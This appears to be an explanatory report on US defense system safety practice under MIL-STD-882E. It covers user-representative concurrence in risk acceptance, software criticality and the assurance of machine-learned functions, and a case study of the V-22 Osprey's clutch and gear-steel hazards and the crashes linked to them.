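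*This Way to the Egress*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the program's director, Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, described a later fix, a seat switch that very light pilots would set before flying. He also argued that the problem was well understood and less serious than a report by the Pentagon's test office had made it sound.

The seat's manufacturer, Martin-Baker, announced that the Air Force had validated the test results and lifted the weight restriction on May 2, 2017. The first aircraft with a modified seat flew two days later. While technicians installed the remaining modification kits, the fleet had both modified and unmodified seats. The hazard record for that period needed to identify which aircraft had modified seats, so that a unit could tell which ones a 120-pound pilot could safely fly.

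## Getting the user representative's concurrence

The program executive officer cannot properly accept the ground vehicle's Serious risk until the decision package includes the user representative's concurrence. To get it, the program first has to work out which command represents the people exposed to the hazard.

### Which command to ask

For fielding, the user representative is the command that the department designated in its requirements process. For any other event, it is the command responsible for the people exposed. Forbes counts a system reaching initial operating capability, reaching full operating capability, and its "bed down" at a base as fielding events. Other events include developmental and operational tests, field evaluations by users, and air shows.

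A program may therefore need different representatives at different times. The test command concurred before the ground vehicle's early driving test because its technicians would stand near the prototype. That concurrence does not cover fielding, when the technicians at risk belong to other units.

A single test can also expose people from more than one command. For example, the technicians may belong to a test command while an operational unit lends the drivers. The definition of a user representative in the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E (882E) refers to one command or agency and doesn't cover this case, so it is safest to ask both for concurrence. 882E also requires the program manager and the contractor to define how user representatives will concur in their system safety approach. A list of planned events and the representative for each would settle most of these questions well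 before a test.

The representative's rank must match that of the risk acceptance authority. In Forbes's examples, a general officer deals with another general officer or with a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of federal civilian managers. 882E does not explain the requirement, but a major would find it hard to refuse a general who wants a test to go ahead. A senior representative can also commit the command to the consequences of a refusal, such as leaving several vehicles out of use for six months.

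The drawback of matching ranks is that the higher the risk, the further the person who concurs is likely to be from the people who face it. A general who concurs with a High risk may never have opened one of the vehicle's service panels, so the general should hear from someone who has.

### When the representative must concur

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), only Serious and High risks need the user representative's concurrence, so the risk assessment code determines whether users have a formal say. The ground vehicle's program needs concurrence at 1D, but at 1E the program manager can accept the risk without it, even though the vehicle could still kill a technician. A representative who waits for the decision package may never see a hazard that engineers have moved from 1D to 1E. The instruction makes the representative part of the process throughout the system's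 life, so the representative can ask to see the evidence for such a change before the program adopts the new code.

The user representative must concur before the risk is accepted, so a signature collected afterward does not meet the rule. The Air Force's 2015 procedure for newly discovered High risks in fielded systems was looser, because it allowed the users' silence to take the place of formal concurrence for several days.

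Gill explains that in a joint program, the user representative of each participating service must concur before the lead service's official can accept a Serious or High risk. A program that supplies the Navy, the Army and the Air Force therefore needs three concurrences. For Medium and Low risks, users from each service must still be involved.

882E is less clear on this point because it allows a designated command to represent "single or multiple users", so a lead service could argue that one signature is enough. Gill's reading, based on the 2012 policy and a draft guidebook, better fits the purpose of the rule, since a Navy command is not responsible for Air Force crews. If one service refuses, the program could seek acceptance only for use by the others, because an acceptance covers a particular way of operating the system.

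Under the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014), the services' weapon safety boards also review joint weapons together and issue one set of findings. The program must submit its safety data at least 45 days before the review. The joint review gives every user representative the same evidence, but the boards' findings do not replace a user representative's concurrence.

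### Whether concurrence is a veto

Forbes and Gill appear to disagree about how much power the user representative has. Forbes writes that users "can prevent acceptance" of a risk they find unacceptable. Gill calls concurrence "a recommendation to the acceptance authority", which might suggest that the authority can override a refusal.

But Gill says that the authority can decide against accepting a risk even after the users have concurred. Gill does not claim that the authority can accept a risk the users have refused, and states that concurrence must come before acceptance. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and a representative's refusal prevents the official from accepting the risk.

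If the representative concurs and the official accepts the risk, people may be exposed to the hazard under the terms of the decision. Both should sign the same terms. If the ground vehicle's representative agrees to six months of powered servicing on the condition that technicians clean the switches, the program executive officer's decision should include that condition.

If the representative concurs but the official declines to accept the risk, the program must reduce the risk or cancel the event. The Air Force's 2015 procedure narrowed this choice for High risks on fielded aircraft. Once the user representative concurred, an acquisition executive who did not support grounding the fleet had to sign the risk acceptance.

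A refusal by the representative is harder to deal with, because neither 882E nor DoDI 5000.88 sets out what happens next. The paragraphs that require concurrence give no deadline for a reply and name no higher official to settle a disagreement. Concurrence makes more sense as a condition of acceptance, although the instruction's statement that the representative "will provide formal concurrence" could be read literally as an obligation to agree. That reading would make the step pointless, and Gill explicitly mentions non-concurrence as a possible outcome.

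According to Forbes, if the acquisition executive and the user representative do not agree to accept a High risk, nobody should use the system until the program lowers the risk or operational commanders accept it. The representative can block the executive's acceptance but cannot ground an aircraft fleet, because operational commanders can still accept the risk. Under the 2015 procedure, if either the representative or the executive refused the risk, the commander of each command using the aircraft decided whether to ground its aircraft, so some units could keep using an aircraft whose risk the representative had refused.

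The user representative's veto is probably stronger before a test, because the representative is then the command responsible for the people involved and can usually keep them from taking part.

If the user representative refuses to concur, the program should ask for the reasons in writing and treat them as an engineering problem. For example, if the ground vehicle's representative refuses because nobody has shown that cleaning the switches works, the program could test the cleaning on muddy vehicles, ask for concurrence for a shorter period, or stop servicing vehicles with the power on. It should not revise the code from 1D to 1E without new evidence, since that would remove the need for concurrence without reducing the risk to technicians.

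### System risk and operational risk

The user representative's concurrence applies only to system risks, because commanders accept operational risks on their own authority. If grit stops the ground vehicle's interlock from working, the danger to a technician is a system risk. If a commander sends the technician to repair a vehicle under artillery fire, the danger from the shells is an operational risk.

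Once a system is in the field, the commander must decide whether to keep using equipment with a known fault. Gill explains that this operational decision becomes, in effect, the users' concurrence or non-concurrence with the system risk. Formal acceptance stays with the acquisition officials.

In Forbes's account, the 2015 procedure even lets a commander accept a High system risk that the acquisition executive or the user representative has refused. This is hard to reconcile with DoDI 5000.88, which names only acquisition officials as acceptance authorities. The best reading is that the commander takes responsibility for that command's continued use of the system, but the system still lacks the acceptance that the instruction requires.

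The hazard tracking system should show both facts. An entry might read "not accepted by the component acquisition executive; in use by one command on its commander's authority", with the commander's name and the date. If the entry read only "risk accepted", another unit might assume that the decision covered its own vehicles.

Programs should also be careful about calling a hazard operational, because that label takes it outside the acceptance process. A rough check is whether the hazard would exist during ordinary peacetime use at a home base. The blocked interlock would, so it remains a system risk even if the switch fails in a war zone.

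### The people without a signature

The user representative is an institution, and the technicians who work beside the vehicle do not sign the concurrence themselves. The command that represents them has its own reasons to want the vehicle, since it may have requested it and may need it for its missions. Its concurrence is evidence that the users' leaders thought the risk worth taking, but weaker evidence that the technicians agreed or were even asked.

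The rules on concurrence don't designate anyone to represent the public, although 882E requires programs to consider the public when they identify hazards. At an air show, the command responsible for the pilots and ground crew can concur with a Serious risk, but no one has to concur on behalf of the spectators.

An allied air force that buys the same aircraft as the US military can make its own safety decisions, but DoDI 5000.88 gives it no formal say in the American one. The user representative for fielding comes from an American requirements process, and the instruction deals with joint programs only among the Defense Department's own components. It also gives no formal say to residents near American bases abroad.

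In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) examine this gap between the people who decide on a defense system and the people it may harm. Their example is an air defense system placed among civilians. Even if its missile destroys a target as planned, debris may fall on people. Under 882E, the procuring authority accepts the risk of such unintended harm. Civilian safety engineering instead ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, as set out in an international guide for writers of safety standards. An official may be willing to accept a risk that the public would not tolerate.

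Public tolerance of risk can also change during a system's life. Braun and colleagues suspect that people would barely tolerate an accidental missile launch in peacetime but might judge the same risk very differently under threat of attack. Since development can take decades, engineers may have to design for a security situation they cannot foresee.

The paper proposes weighing three kinds of risk together: unintended harm from the system, intended harm to its target, and harm from the external threat. A decision maker would compare the risks of deploying the air defense system with those of leaving the area undefended. This is fairer than considering falling debris alone, but it requires predicting an attacker's behavior, which the authors concede is extremely hard.

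They also argue that this weighing does not shift risk unfairly between groups, because the benefit and the damage belong to the same scenario. That argument is not convincing, because one scenario can affect different people. An interception might save a government building but drop debris on a neighborhood several kilometers away, and nobody has to ask the residents.

The paper proposes communicating honestly with the public while withholding some details that could help an attacker. Residents would learn more about the risk but would not gain any power to refuse it. The paper is conceptual and includes no data on what residents would accept.

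### How NASA obtains consent

NASA's rules give more weight to the consent of those who bear the risk. Under NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), when an activity puts people such as astronauts or pilots at risk, their official spokespersons and supervisors must formally consent on their behalf. NASA's Administrator consents on behalf of the public. The consent rule has no threshold like the one between Medium and Serious. A policy issued by NASA (2008) was stricter. It required the risk takers themselves to volunteer and a supervisor to consent as well, to protect people who might be reluctant to turn down an inappropriate risk. NASA now lists a 2022 edition of that policy, and a governance handbook from NASA (2023) allows either the risk takers or their spokespersons and supervisors to give agreement. If an independent technical authority does not concur with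 a manager's decision to accept a risk, the decision goes up one level.

Individual consent suits a small crew of astronauts better than a fleet of vehicles whose technicians change every year. It would also mean less in a military unit, where a technician may feel unable to refuse. But a defense program could ask some of the technicians who will do the work to read the hazard description and send their objections directly to the user representative. For the ground vehicle, they might point out that nobody can clean a panel switch properly in the dark.

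## Accepting the risk of software that has not been fully analyzed

A risk assessment code combines severity with probability, which engineers can rarely estimate for software. The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E therefore has them consider how thoroughly they have examined the software and how much control it has over dangerous hardware. If part of the examination has not been done, the program must record the gap as a risk, then either complete the examination or have an official accept the risk.

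### Why failure rates don't work for software

The ground vehicle's panel switch can wear out, so opening and closing it 10,000 times gives some idea of how often it will fail, but software does not wear out. If the control code mishandles a lost radio signal while the vehicle is reversing, the vehicle will misbehave whenever those conditions coincide, and only then. Repeating one test 10,000 times would mostly run the same lines of code each time. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls such software failures systematic rather than random, and says the established solution is to build software with increasingly rigorous techniques.

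882E adds that historical data cannot supply the probability, because developers generally write software for one application. Brake records from an older vehicle are useful if the new one has the same brakes, but records of the old control software are of little use once programmers have rewritten it.

Probability still matters, since the standard rules out relying "solely" on severity and probability, and the hazard as a whole still gets a code. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide to the software work, has engineers assume the worst about the software's unknown failure probability. They set it to one in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a mishap back through the failures that could combine to cause it. Suppose a technician is in danger only if the software sends a wrong command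 and the interlock also fails, which it does once in 3,000 uses. With the software's failure probability set to one, the calculated probability of danger is one in 3,000, and all of the protection comes from the interlock. Without an interlock, the calculated probability is one, which shows that the design depends entirely on the software.

### The five control categories

Engineers first list the functions whose failure could contribute to a mishap, then assign each one a software control category. The examples below assume the program adds software to let the ground vehicle drive itself.

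| Software control category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no planned way to detect a problem and intervene before a mishap | Steers and brakes among soldiers on foot, with no other means of stopping in time |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information that requires immediate operator action | Steers and brakes, but a separate sensor can cut the motors in time |
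| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Proposes a movement that the operator must confirm and that two separate obstacle sensors can block |
| 4. Influential | Gives the operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting on it | Shows slopes on a map for route planning |
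| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety-significant information | Counts miles for supply records |

"Autonomous" here refers to the software's control over hardware, not its intelligence. A few lines of ordinary code that release a brake belong in category 1 if nothing can intervene in time, while an AI model that only suggests routes may belong in category 4.

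Programs are most likely to argue over the line between categories 1 and 2, because a supervisor with a stop button looks like a safety mechanism. If the vehicle travels at 5 meters per second and a soldier steps out 4 meters ahead, the supervisor has less than 0.8 seconds to notice, decide and press the button, because the vehicle also needs room to brake. A stop button that leaves so little time to react should not move the function out of category 1.

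The standard's wording is little help on timing. For displays that require immediate operator action, it assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. The drafters presumably meant that the time required does not exceed the time available, but Arnold Engineering Development Complex repeated the sentence unchanged in its May 2026 supplement. A reviewer should ask for measured reaction times.

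### The criticality index and the work it requires

The control category and the severity of the possible mishap together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
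| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This matrix resembles the risk matrix but does not measure risk, because it does not include likelihood. An index of 1 means that engineers must examine the function more closely, not that the design is unacceptable. MIL-STD-882E calls the required depth and breadth of analysis and testing the level of rigor.

| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is unspecified or incomplete |
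|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; conduct in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; conduct in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; conduct in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Conduct safety-specific testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function does not affect safety | None |

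Only software at index 1 requires code analysis. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities list questions for this analysis: whether events happen in the right order, whether the code handles abnormal inputs, whether corrupted data could lead to a wrong decision, and whether any unused code remains. Testing can miss such faults. For example, a leftover routine that switches off the obstacle sensors for factory calibration could stay inactive through every test drive, then run when an unusual radio message arrives.

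The required work appears in Section 4 of 882E, so a contractor must do it even if the contract names no optional tasks. But "analysis of architecture" could take an afternoon or a month. The joint guide therefore includes a longer list of tasks, which the program office and the developer can tailor if both approve the result. It says that budgets and schedules may influence the tailoring, and that this will probably add safety risk. Guidance in 882E says a tailored matrix should require at least as much work as the standard one.

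### When the work is missing

The right-hand column above comes from the part of the standard that practitioners know as Table VI. For each gap, the program manager must document a choice between paying for the work and preparing a formal risk assessment so that an official can accept the risk at the stated level. This applies whether the contract never specified the work or the contractor failed to finish it.

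This rule constrains program managers more for software at index 1 or 2. They can fund the missing work but cannot accept the High or Serious risk of leaving it undone. For index 3 or 4, a program manager can both save money by skipping the work and accept the resulting risk. Index 3 includes influential software linked to Catastrophic hazards, so a program manager could skip the architecture analysis of a display connected with a possible death without asking anyone more senior.

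Finishing the work does not by itself make the risk Low, because engineers use the results to reassess the hazard and the results may be bad, according to a 2012 briefing to the National Defense Industrial Association. The example criteria in 882E rate a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions would remain to prevent a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three.

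Arnold Engineering Development Complex's tailored version of these rules could easily confuse a visiting program. Its supplement converts an ordinary Serious risk to the local level "Medium", but treats a Serious software risk as High. Index 2 software therefore needs code analysis there, which 882E does not require. If the program skips that analysis, the complex's commander must accept the risk.

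### A skipped code analysis

Suppose the self-driving vehicle is ready for trials with soldiers walking nearby. One function detects people and stops the vehicle. Its severity is Catastrophic because a failure could kill someone, and it is in category 1 because nothing else can stop the vehicle in time. Together, these ratings give the function an index of 1.

The contractor has analyzed the requirements, architecture and design, and has completed 600 test drives past mannequins without a collision. It has not analyzed the code, which would take four months and cost $400,000. (All the figures are invented.) The hazard tracking system should list the function's contribution to risk as High and give the missing code analysis as the reason. If the program manager does not pay for the analysis, the request to accept the risk goes to the component acquisition executive, who can accept it only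 after the user representative concurs.

The 600 clean drives do not change this. Even if treated as a statistical sample, they would show only that collisions happen on fewer than about one drive in 200 under the test conditions.

The program might instead add an independent bumper switch that cuts power to the motors. If the switch works quickly enough to protect a person, the function moves to category 2, but its index stays at 1 because the possible mishap is still Catastrophic. The program would therefore still have to do the code analysis. Requiring an operator to confirm every movement, with redundant safeguards backing up the operator, would bring the function to category 3 and index 2, which does not require code analysis, but the vehicle would no longer drive itself.

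Nobody can credibly estimate the losses that unanalyzed code might cause. An honest decision package for the acquisition executive would list the unanswered questions, the cost and delay of answering them, and any temporary limits, such as running the trials at walking pace with soldiers behind a barrier. Since the answers would cost only $400,000 and take four months, the executive would have good reason to refuse anything broader than such limited use. If the executive does accept the risk, the joint guide advises reassessing that acceptance under the next contract.

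### Functions that a machine has learned

Now suppose the person detector is a neural network. Programmers write the code that runs the network, but its behavior comes mainly from its weights, a large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training on example images. An analyst could answer all of the joint guide's questions about the code and still not know whether the vehicle will stop for a soldier crawling through tall grass.

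882E defines software as computer instructions and associated data, so the weights are part of the software. A program could mark the code analysis complete after reviewing only the instructions, but it would have learned almost nothing about the hazard. The better reading is that the work remains incomplete, and the contribution High, until the military department or agency approves an alternative that examines the learned behavior. This is an inference, because the standard's table of required work has no separate provision for learned functions. Hales lists no software or machine-learning edits among the 2023 changes to the standard.

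Learned functions also make probability, which the standard set aside, relevant again. NAVAIR (2021), the Navy's aviation command, argued in slides that expectations for an AI system should include a likelihood of success. Engineers can measure how often a detector misses people in a set of test images. If it finds everyone in 3,000 images, its miss rate is probably below one in 1,000 for images of that kind.

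*Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Navy researchers, warns that learned models are tied to their training data and brittle in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a detector tested in summer may fail in snow. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds that small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee a model's behavior.

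### What could count as equivalent rigor

Examining the data and training that produced the behavior may be the closest substitute for reading the code. In slides on Army armaments, Schumeg calls for a complete and certified data set before training begins. A briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), lists further points to check, including whether training covers the safety-relevant cases, whether training and testing are independent, and what limits apply when developers prune a model to make it smaller. For the vehicle, an analyst might confirm that the training images include people crawling, at night and in rain, and that the test images came from a different collection.

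Such checks don't establish how much evidence is enough. Kapusta and colleagues, who work at the Pentagon's AI office and two research organizations, propose an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will do its job within a defined scope without unacceptable risk. They use 882E's definition of a hazard but widen it to cover harm to society and to the mission. Their framework lets the developer choose the risk assessment methods, which makes it flexible but leaves a program manager without a fixed point for closing a High gap. Lange and colleagues pair a similar argument with the level of rigor and ask whether weak rigor would undermine it. This seems the better fit for 882E, because a persuasive argument could otherwise hide inadequate testing.

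Other researchers start from the system around the model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that traditional hazard analysis works best when mishaps come from broken components, whereas a system that includes AI can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. It favors system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for commands that are unsafe in context. A braking command, for example, can be missing, unnecessary, badly timed or too short. Engineers can do this analysis without interpreting the model's weights. It shows where a missed detection would matter but not how often the detector will miss, and Mutuel calls such analyses "an avenue but not a complete solution".

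AI may also do some of the checking. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes tools that use AI to turn plain-English requirements into tested components. In one example, a NASA experimental rover is required to keep moving along its path until it reaches a traffic cone. The approach could make thorough testing cheaper, but the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities expect a program to validate the tools it uses to verify safety-significant software. If the checking tool is a learned model, the program has to justify that model as well as the one it is checking.

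Two further proposals address different weaknesses in 882E. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds that the standard gives little detail on how to match mitigation measures to risk, and draws on a car-industry safety standard to address this. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* cites work that adapted 882E to language models by adding harms and severity categories. New severity categories could change a function's index, but they would not give analysts a method for examining a neural network.

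None of these proposals is an approved, department-wide replacement for code analysis. In 2022, Nagy was already leading a joint effort to set a level of rigor for AI-enabled systems. Two years later, slides by Lange, Nagy and colleagues still described testing and verification of machine learning as "not settled science". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) set out a research agenda for the field. Mutuel listed AI as a topic for a future 882F and reported that the Aviation and Missile Command had begun updating its software safety regulation for AI. DeLuca and Vega list the Pentagon's AI office among the specialist groups in the working group on the standard's future.

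For now, a program with a learned function at index 1 has to propose its own alternative tasks and get them approved under its service's policy. It should do so before training starts, because nobody can certify a test set as independent once developers have used it to tune the model.

Retraining changes the weights, which creates a new software configuration that the old acceptance does not cover. Kapusta and colleagues call for revalidation at intervals or after particular events, but 882E does not specify how much of the earlier work a program must repeat for a learned function. If the vehicle's developers retrained the detector every month and the gap stayed at High, the program would need the component acquisition executive's signature 12 times a year.

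## Keeping the loop closed after fielding: the V-22 Osprey

A program office must keep tracking hazards after a system enters service. MIL-STD-882E, quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 8 "Manage Life-Cycle Risk"*, requires the office to consider changes in interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions, along with mishap and system health data. The program office and the users must also tell each other about new hazards and changed risks.

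The V-22 Osprey program identified and recorded many of its hazards. But it was slow to fix some of the worst, failed to put some risks through formal acceptance, and did not tell pilots about a flaw in the steel of their gearboxes. That flaw is the probable cause of a crash off Japan in November 2023 that killed all eight people aboard. The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication* (2024) reports that the manufacturer and the Navy had known about the flaw since 2011.

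The Osprey is a tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. The Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy fly it, and Bell and Boeing build it. A joint program office manages all three versions under Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR). The Department of the Navy leads the program, so its officials accept the aircraft's risks. Since 2022, four crashes have killed 20 service members.

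Each engine turns a rotor through a proprotor gearbox. A shaft connects the two sides so that one engine can drive both rotors if the other fails. Two hazards in this drive system, a slipping clutch and flawed gear steel, account for 13 of the 20 deaths.

### Hard clutch engagement

The clutch is in the input quill assembly, which connects the engine to the gearbox. If the clutch slips, the aircraft automatically shifts all power to the other engine. When the clutch grabs again, power usually returns within moments, and the jolt can damage the drive system badly enough for the crew to lose control. Engineers call this a hard clutch engagement.

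The program first observed a hard clutch engagement in 2010 and rated the hazard 1D (I-D in Navy documents), or Serious. According to NAVAIR's comprehensive review of the Osprey, published in December 2025 and quoted by The Air Current, engineers then redesigned the clutch, tested it for faults, and updated crew procedures and simulators. However, they had an "incomplete understanding" of how the input quill assembly failed, and the events continued. FlightGlobal reports that the services lifted earlier groundings over the problem without finding a mechanical solution.

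On June 8, 2022, an Osprey crashed during low-altitude gunnery runs near Glamis, California, killing five marines. Rosenberg reports in *US Marine Corps MV-22 crash traced to hard clutch engagement* that investigators found no fault in the maintenance or the crew's conduct.

Eight months later, on February 3, 2023, the services limited how long an input quill assembly could stay in use before replacement. NAVAIR attributed the limit to a progressive increase in events and continuing engineering analysis. The Navy told Janes that it had confirmed 15 events by then. According to NAVAIR's review, the 2023 measures were the first effective ones against the worst credible outcome, and they came 13 years after the first event. The limit didn't require a new design, so the program could have imposed it sooner if engineers had understood that the danger grew with the assembly's hours of use.

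In February 2026, the head of NAVAIR and the responsible program executive officer told Congress that the limit was working. *V-22 Program Update* (Dougherty and Walsh, 2026) cites more than 127,000 flight hours under it without incident. The fleet had experienced 15 events by early 2023 and had flown about 700,000 hours by August 2024, which gives a rate of roughly one event every 47,000 hours. At that rate, 127,000 hours would produce about three events on average, and there would be none about one time in 15 by chance alone. The evidence is probably stronger than this suggests, because events had been growing more frequent before the limit.

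### Flaws in the gear steel

Most of the Osprey's power gears are made of a steel alloy called X-53. Cracks can start at inclusions, which are specks of foreign material trapped in the steel. The inclusions were too small for existing inspection methods to find, and Bell audited its suppliers but found no faulty process to correct.

The timeline below draws on The Air Current's reporting and on passages of NAVAIR's review quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025).

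| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Start of the period in which NAVAIR counts 22 gear cracks from inclusions | The Aviationist |
| 2011 | Bell Boeing and NAVAIR know of inclusions in X-53 | The Air Current |
| 2012 | A system safety risk assessment identifies a 1D risk | The Air Current |
| 2013 | First gear failure in flight attributed to an inclusion | The Air Current |
| 2014 | Bell assesses the risk; the program's safety official later confirms a 1D rating | The Air Current |
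| 2020 | Bell assesses the risk again, adding flight over open water; again 1D | The Air Current |
| 2022 | Bell assesses a related defect in some X-53 steel as Medium | The Air Current |
| November 29, 2023 | Crash off Japan kills eight | The Air Current |
| December 6, 2023 | NAVAIR grounds the fleet, until March 8, 2024 | The Air Current |
| March 2024 | The program office formally accepts the overall inclusion risk | The Aviationist |
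| November 2024 | Another gear fails just before landing in New Mexico; the crew lands safely | The Air Current |
| January 2026 | The program begins fielding gearboxes with cleaner steel | Dougherty and Walsh |

Bell's engineers started their probability estimate with the historical rate of inclusion cracks. They then considered the weight of the critical gears, since a heavier gear is more likely to contain an inclusion. Finally, they estimated how often a crack would destroy the gearbox before the crew could land. Nobody could predict how long a damaged gearbox would last, so in 2014 they assumed that half of the failures would produce a warning and end in a safe landing.

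The resulting estimates ranged from one catastrophic failure per ten million flight hours to more than one per million. The program drew the line between Improbable and Remote at one per million. If no crew landed in time, an estimate just below that line would double and cross into Remote.

Flight over open water affected the estimate even more. In 2020 Bell assumed that Navy Ospreys would spend 80 percent of their time where they could not land promptly, compared with 20 percent for the other services. This raised the Navy's estimate to nearly eight failures per million hours. The risk would have been High at ten per million on the scale that the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center later published.

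For the 2022 assessment, Bell halved its estimates of time over open water to 40 percent for the Navy and 10 percent for the Air Force. The assessment covered only carbide networks, a defect Bell had traced to a change in manufacturing, so its Medium rating did not replace the earlier Serious ratings for inclusions in general.

### Assessed but not accepted

Some news reports of NAVAIR's review appear to contradict this history. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), for example, reported that the program office did not formally assess or accept the gear risk until March 2024.

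The accounts are consistent if Bell's assessments never went through the program's acceptance process. Bell's engineers wrote them and NAVAIR reviewed them, but few people outside the program office saw them. After the 2023 crash, an Air Force investigator asked the program's principal for safety whether anyone had completed acceptances with the Air Force for the 2014 and 2020 risks. The official did not know of any and added, "Those risks were not processed."

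According to The Aviationist, the March 2024 decision also covered the "overall" inclusion risk. NAVAIR had begun a new assessment in January 2024, which was probably the basis for that decision. Engineers had already analyzed the hazard, so the claim that nobody had formally assessed the risk before then may mean that the program office had not made its own assessment of all the affected gears together.

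If the program had sought the users' concurrence in 2014, as the rule for Serious risks required, the assessment would have reached the commands that could tighten landing rules for their crews. Those commands could then have made flying safer, even though any inclusions in the gears would have remained.

In September 2023, two months before the crash, NAVAIR began seeking user concurrence for Medium risks with Catastrophic severity as well. This goes beyond the Department of Defense's rule and gives users a say even if engineers lower a fatal hazard from 1D to 1E.

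The wording of an entry can also hide what a program knows. In June 2024, Vice Admiral Carl Chebi, then NAVAIR's commander, told Congress that the probable cause of the crash was a material failure "we have never seen before in the V-22 program". The gear that failed was a high-speed pinion, and no high-speed pinion had failed before. But seven low-speed pinions, made of the same steel, had confirmed or suspected inclusion failures. An entry for the steel, linked to every gear made from it, would have made that connection easier to see.

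### What pilots were not told

Bell's estimates assumed that pilots would land promptly after a warning of metal chips in the gearbox oil. But before the crash, Air Force rules gave pilots considerable freedom to keep flying.

Magnetic detectors in the gearbox catch metal chips and try to burn off small ones with an electric current. After three such burns in one flight, the rules advised crews to land "as soon as practical", which let the pilot choose where and when. If a chip would not burn off, the crew received a more serious warning and had to land "as soon as possible". They had to land immediately only if there was also another sign of trouble, such as abnormal oil pressure or vibration.

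On November 29, 2023, a V-22 crew received a third chip-burn warning about 12 minutes after the first. The pilot continued toward Okinawa, 300 nautical miles away over open water, while watching for other problems. After two more chip burns and a more serious warning, the pilot turned toward an airfield on the island of Yakushima, about 15 minutes away. Three closer islands had a usable runway or helipads.

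While the aircraft waited for other traffic at Yakushima, a chip detector failed because so much metal had collected on it. The pilot took the detector's failure as evidence that the earlier warnings had been false. The gearbox failed 49 minutes after the first warning, as the aircraft prepared to land.

Vibration sensors had recorded trouble five minutes before the first warning, but crews could not see the data in flight because technicians had to download it on the ground.

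The Air Force's investigation attributed the crash to the gearbox failure and the pilot's decision to keep flying. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, also cited the program's inadequate risk management as a contributing factor. He said the program had not communicated the safety assessments, which limited the services' chances to impose their own protective measures. One senior Air Force evaluator told investigators that, before the crash, they had not expected chips to lead so quickly to the loss of a rotor.

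The Air Force now directs crews to land as soon as practical after the first chip burn and as soon as possible after the second. They must also stay within 30 minutes of a landing site. These measures required no new parts, so the services could have introduced similar ones years earlier.

Stricter rules can lead crews to abandon missions over harmless flakes of metal, because most chip warnings do not come from inclusions. NAVAIR's January 2024 assessment, which The Air Current reviewed, counted more than 600 of the more serious chip warnings since 2005, 40 percent of which led to a gearbox removal. From 2019 to 2023, inclusions accounted for only 2 percent of chip-related removals. A service could reasonably have worried about losing missions this way, but its commanders needed Bell's assessments to make that judgment.

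A prompt landing would not always have saved the aircraft either. Bell had assumed that the five high-speed pinions in each gearbox provided redundancy. Ground tests after the crash showed that a cracked pinion could cause a catastrophic failure in as little as five minutes, and engineers reclassified the part as critical.

If a hazard's probability depends on what users do, the hazard record should state the assumed behavior, and someone should check it against the operating manual. For the Osprey, that would have meant comparing the assumption that a pilot lands promptly after a chip warning with rules that let a pilot keep flying after two warnings.

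The services also shared safety information poorly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that no multi-service conference on Osprey knowledge and emergency procedures took place from 2020 until May 2025. One Marine officer told GAO about relying on "underground" information sharing, and an Air Force officer described depending on friends in other units.

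### The risk after better steel

After the November 2024 gear failure, NAVAIR completed another risk assessment, dated December 17. It counted 20 inclusion failures in about 800,000 flight hours and estimated an average of 7.45 catastrophic failures per million hours, which NAVAIR considered an upper bound.

The program had chosen to melt the steel three times instead of two to remove more impurities. NAVAIR expected this to cut inclusion failures by 85 percent, leaving 15 percent of the original rate:

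7.45 × 0.15 = 1.12 catastrophic failures per million flight hours

This is still above one per million, so the code stays at 1D and the risk at Serious. The assessment forecast that the risk would remain Serious for the foreseeable future, whichever option the program pursued.

The observed rate was lower, at 3.75 per million hours, based on three actual or potential catastrophes in 800,000 hours: the Japan crash, the New Mexico failure and a gear that broke during a factory test. An 85 percent cut would reduce that rate to 0.56 per million and change the code to 1E. But three events, one of them on a test stand, are too few to show which rate is more accurate. It is better to keep the higher-risk code until the new gears have accumulated more hours.

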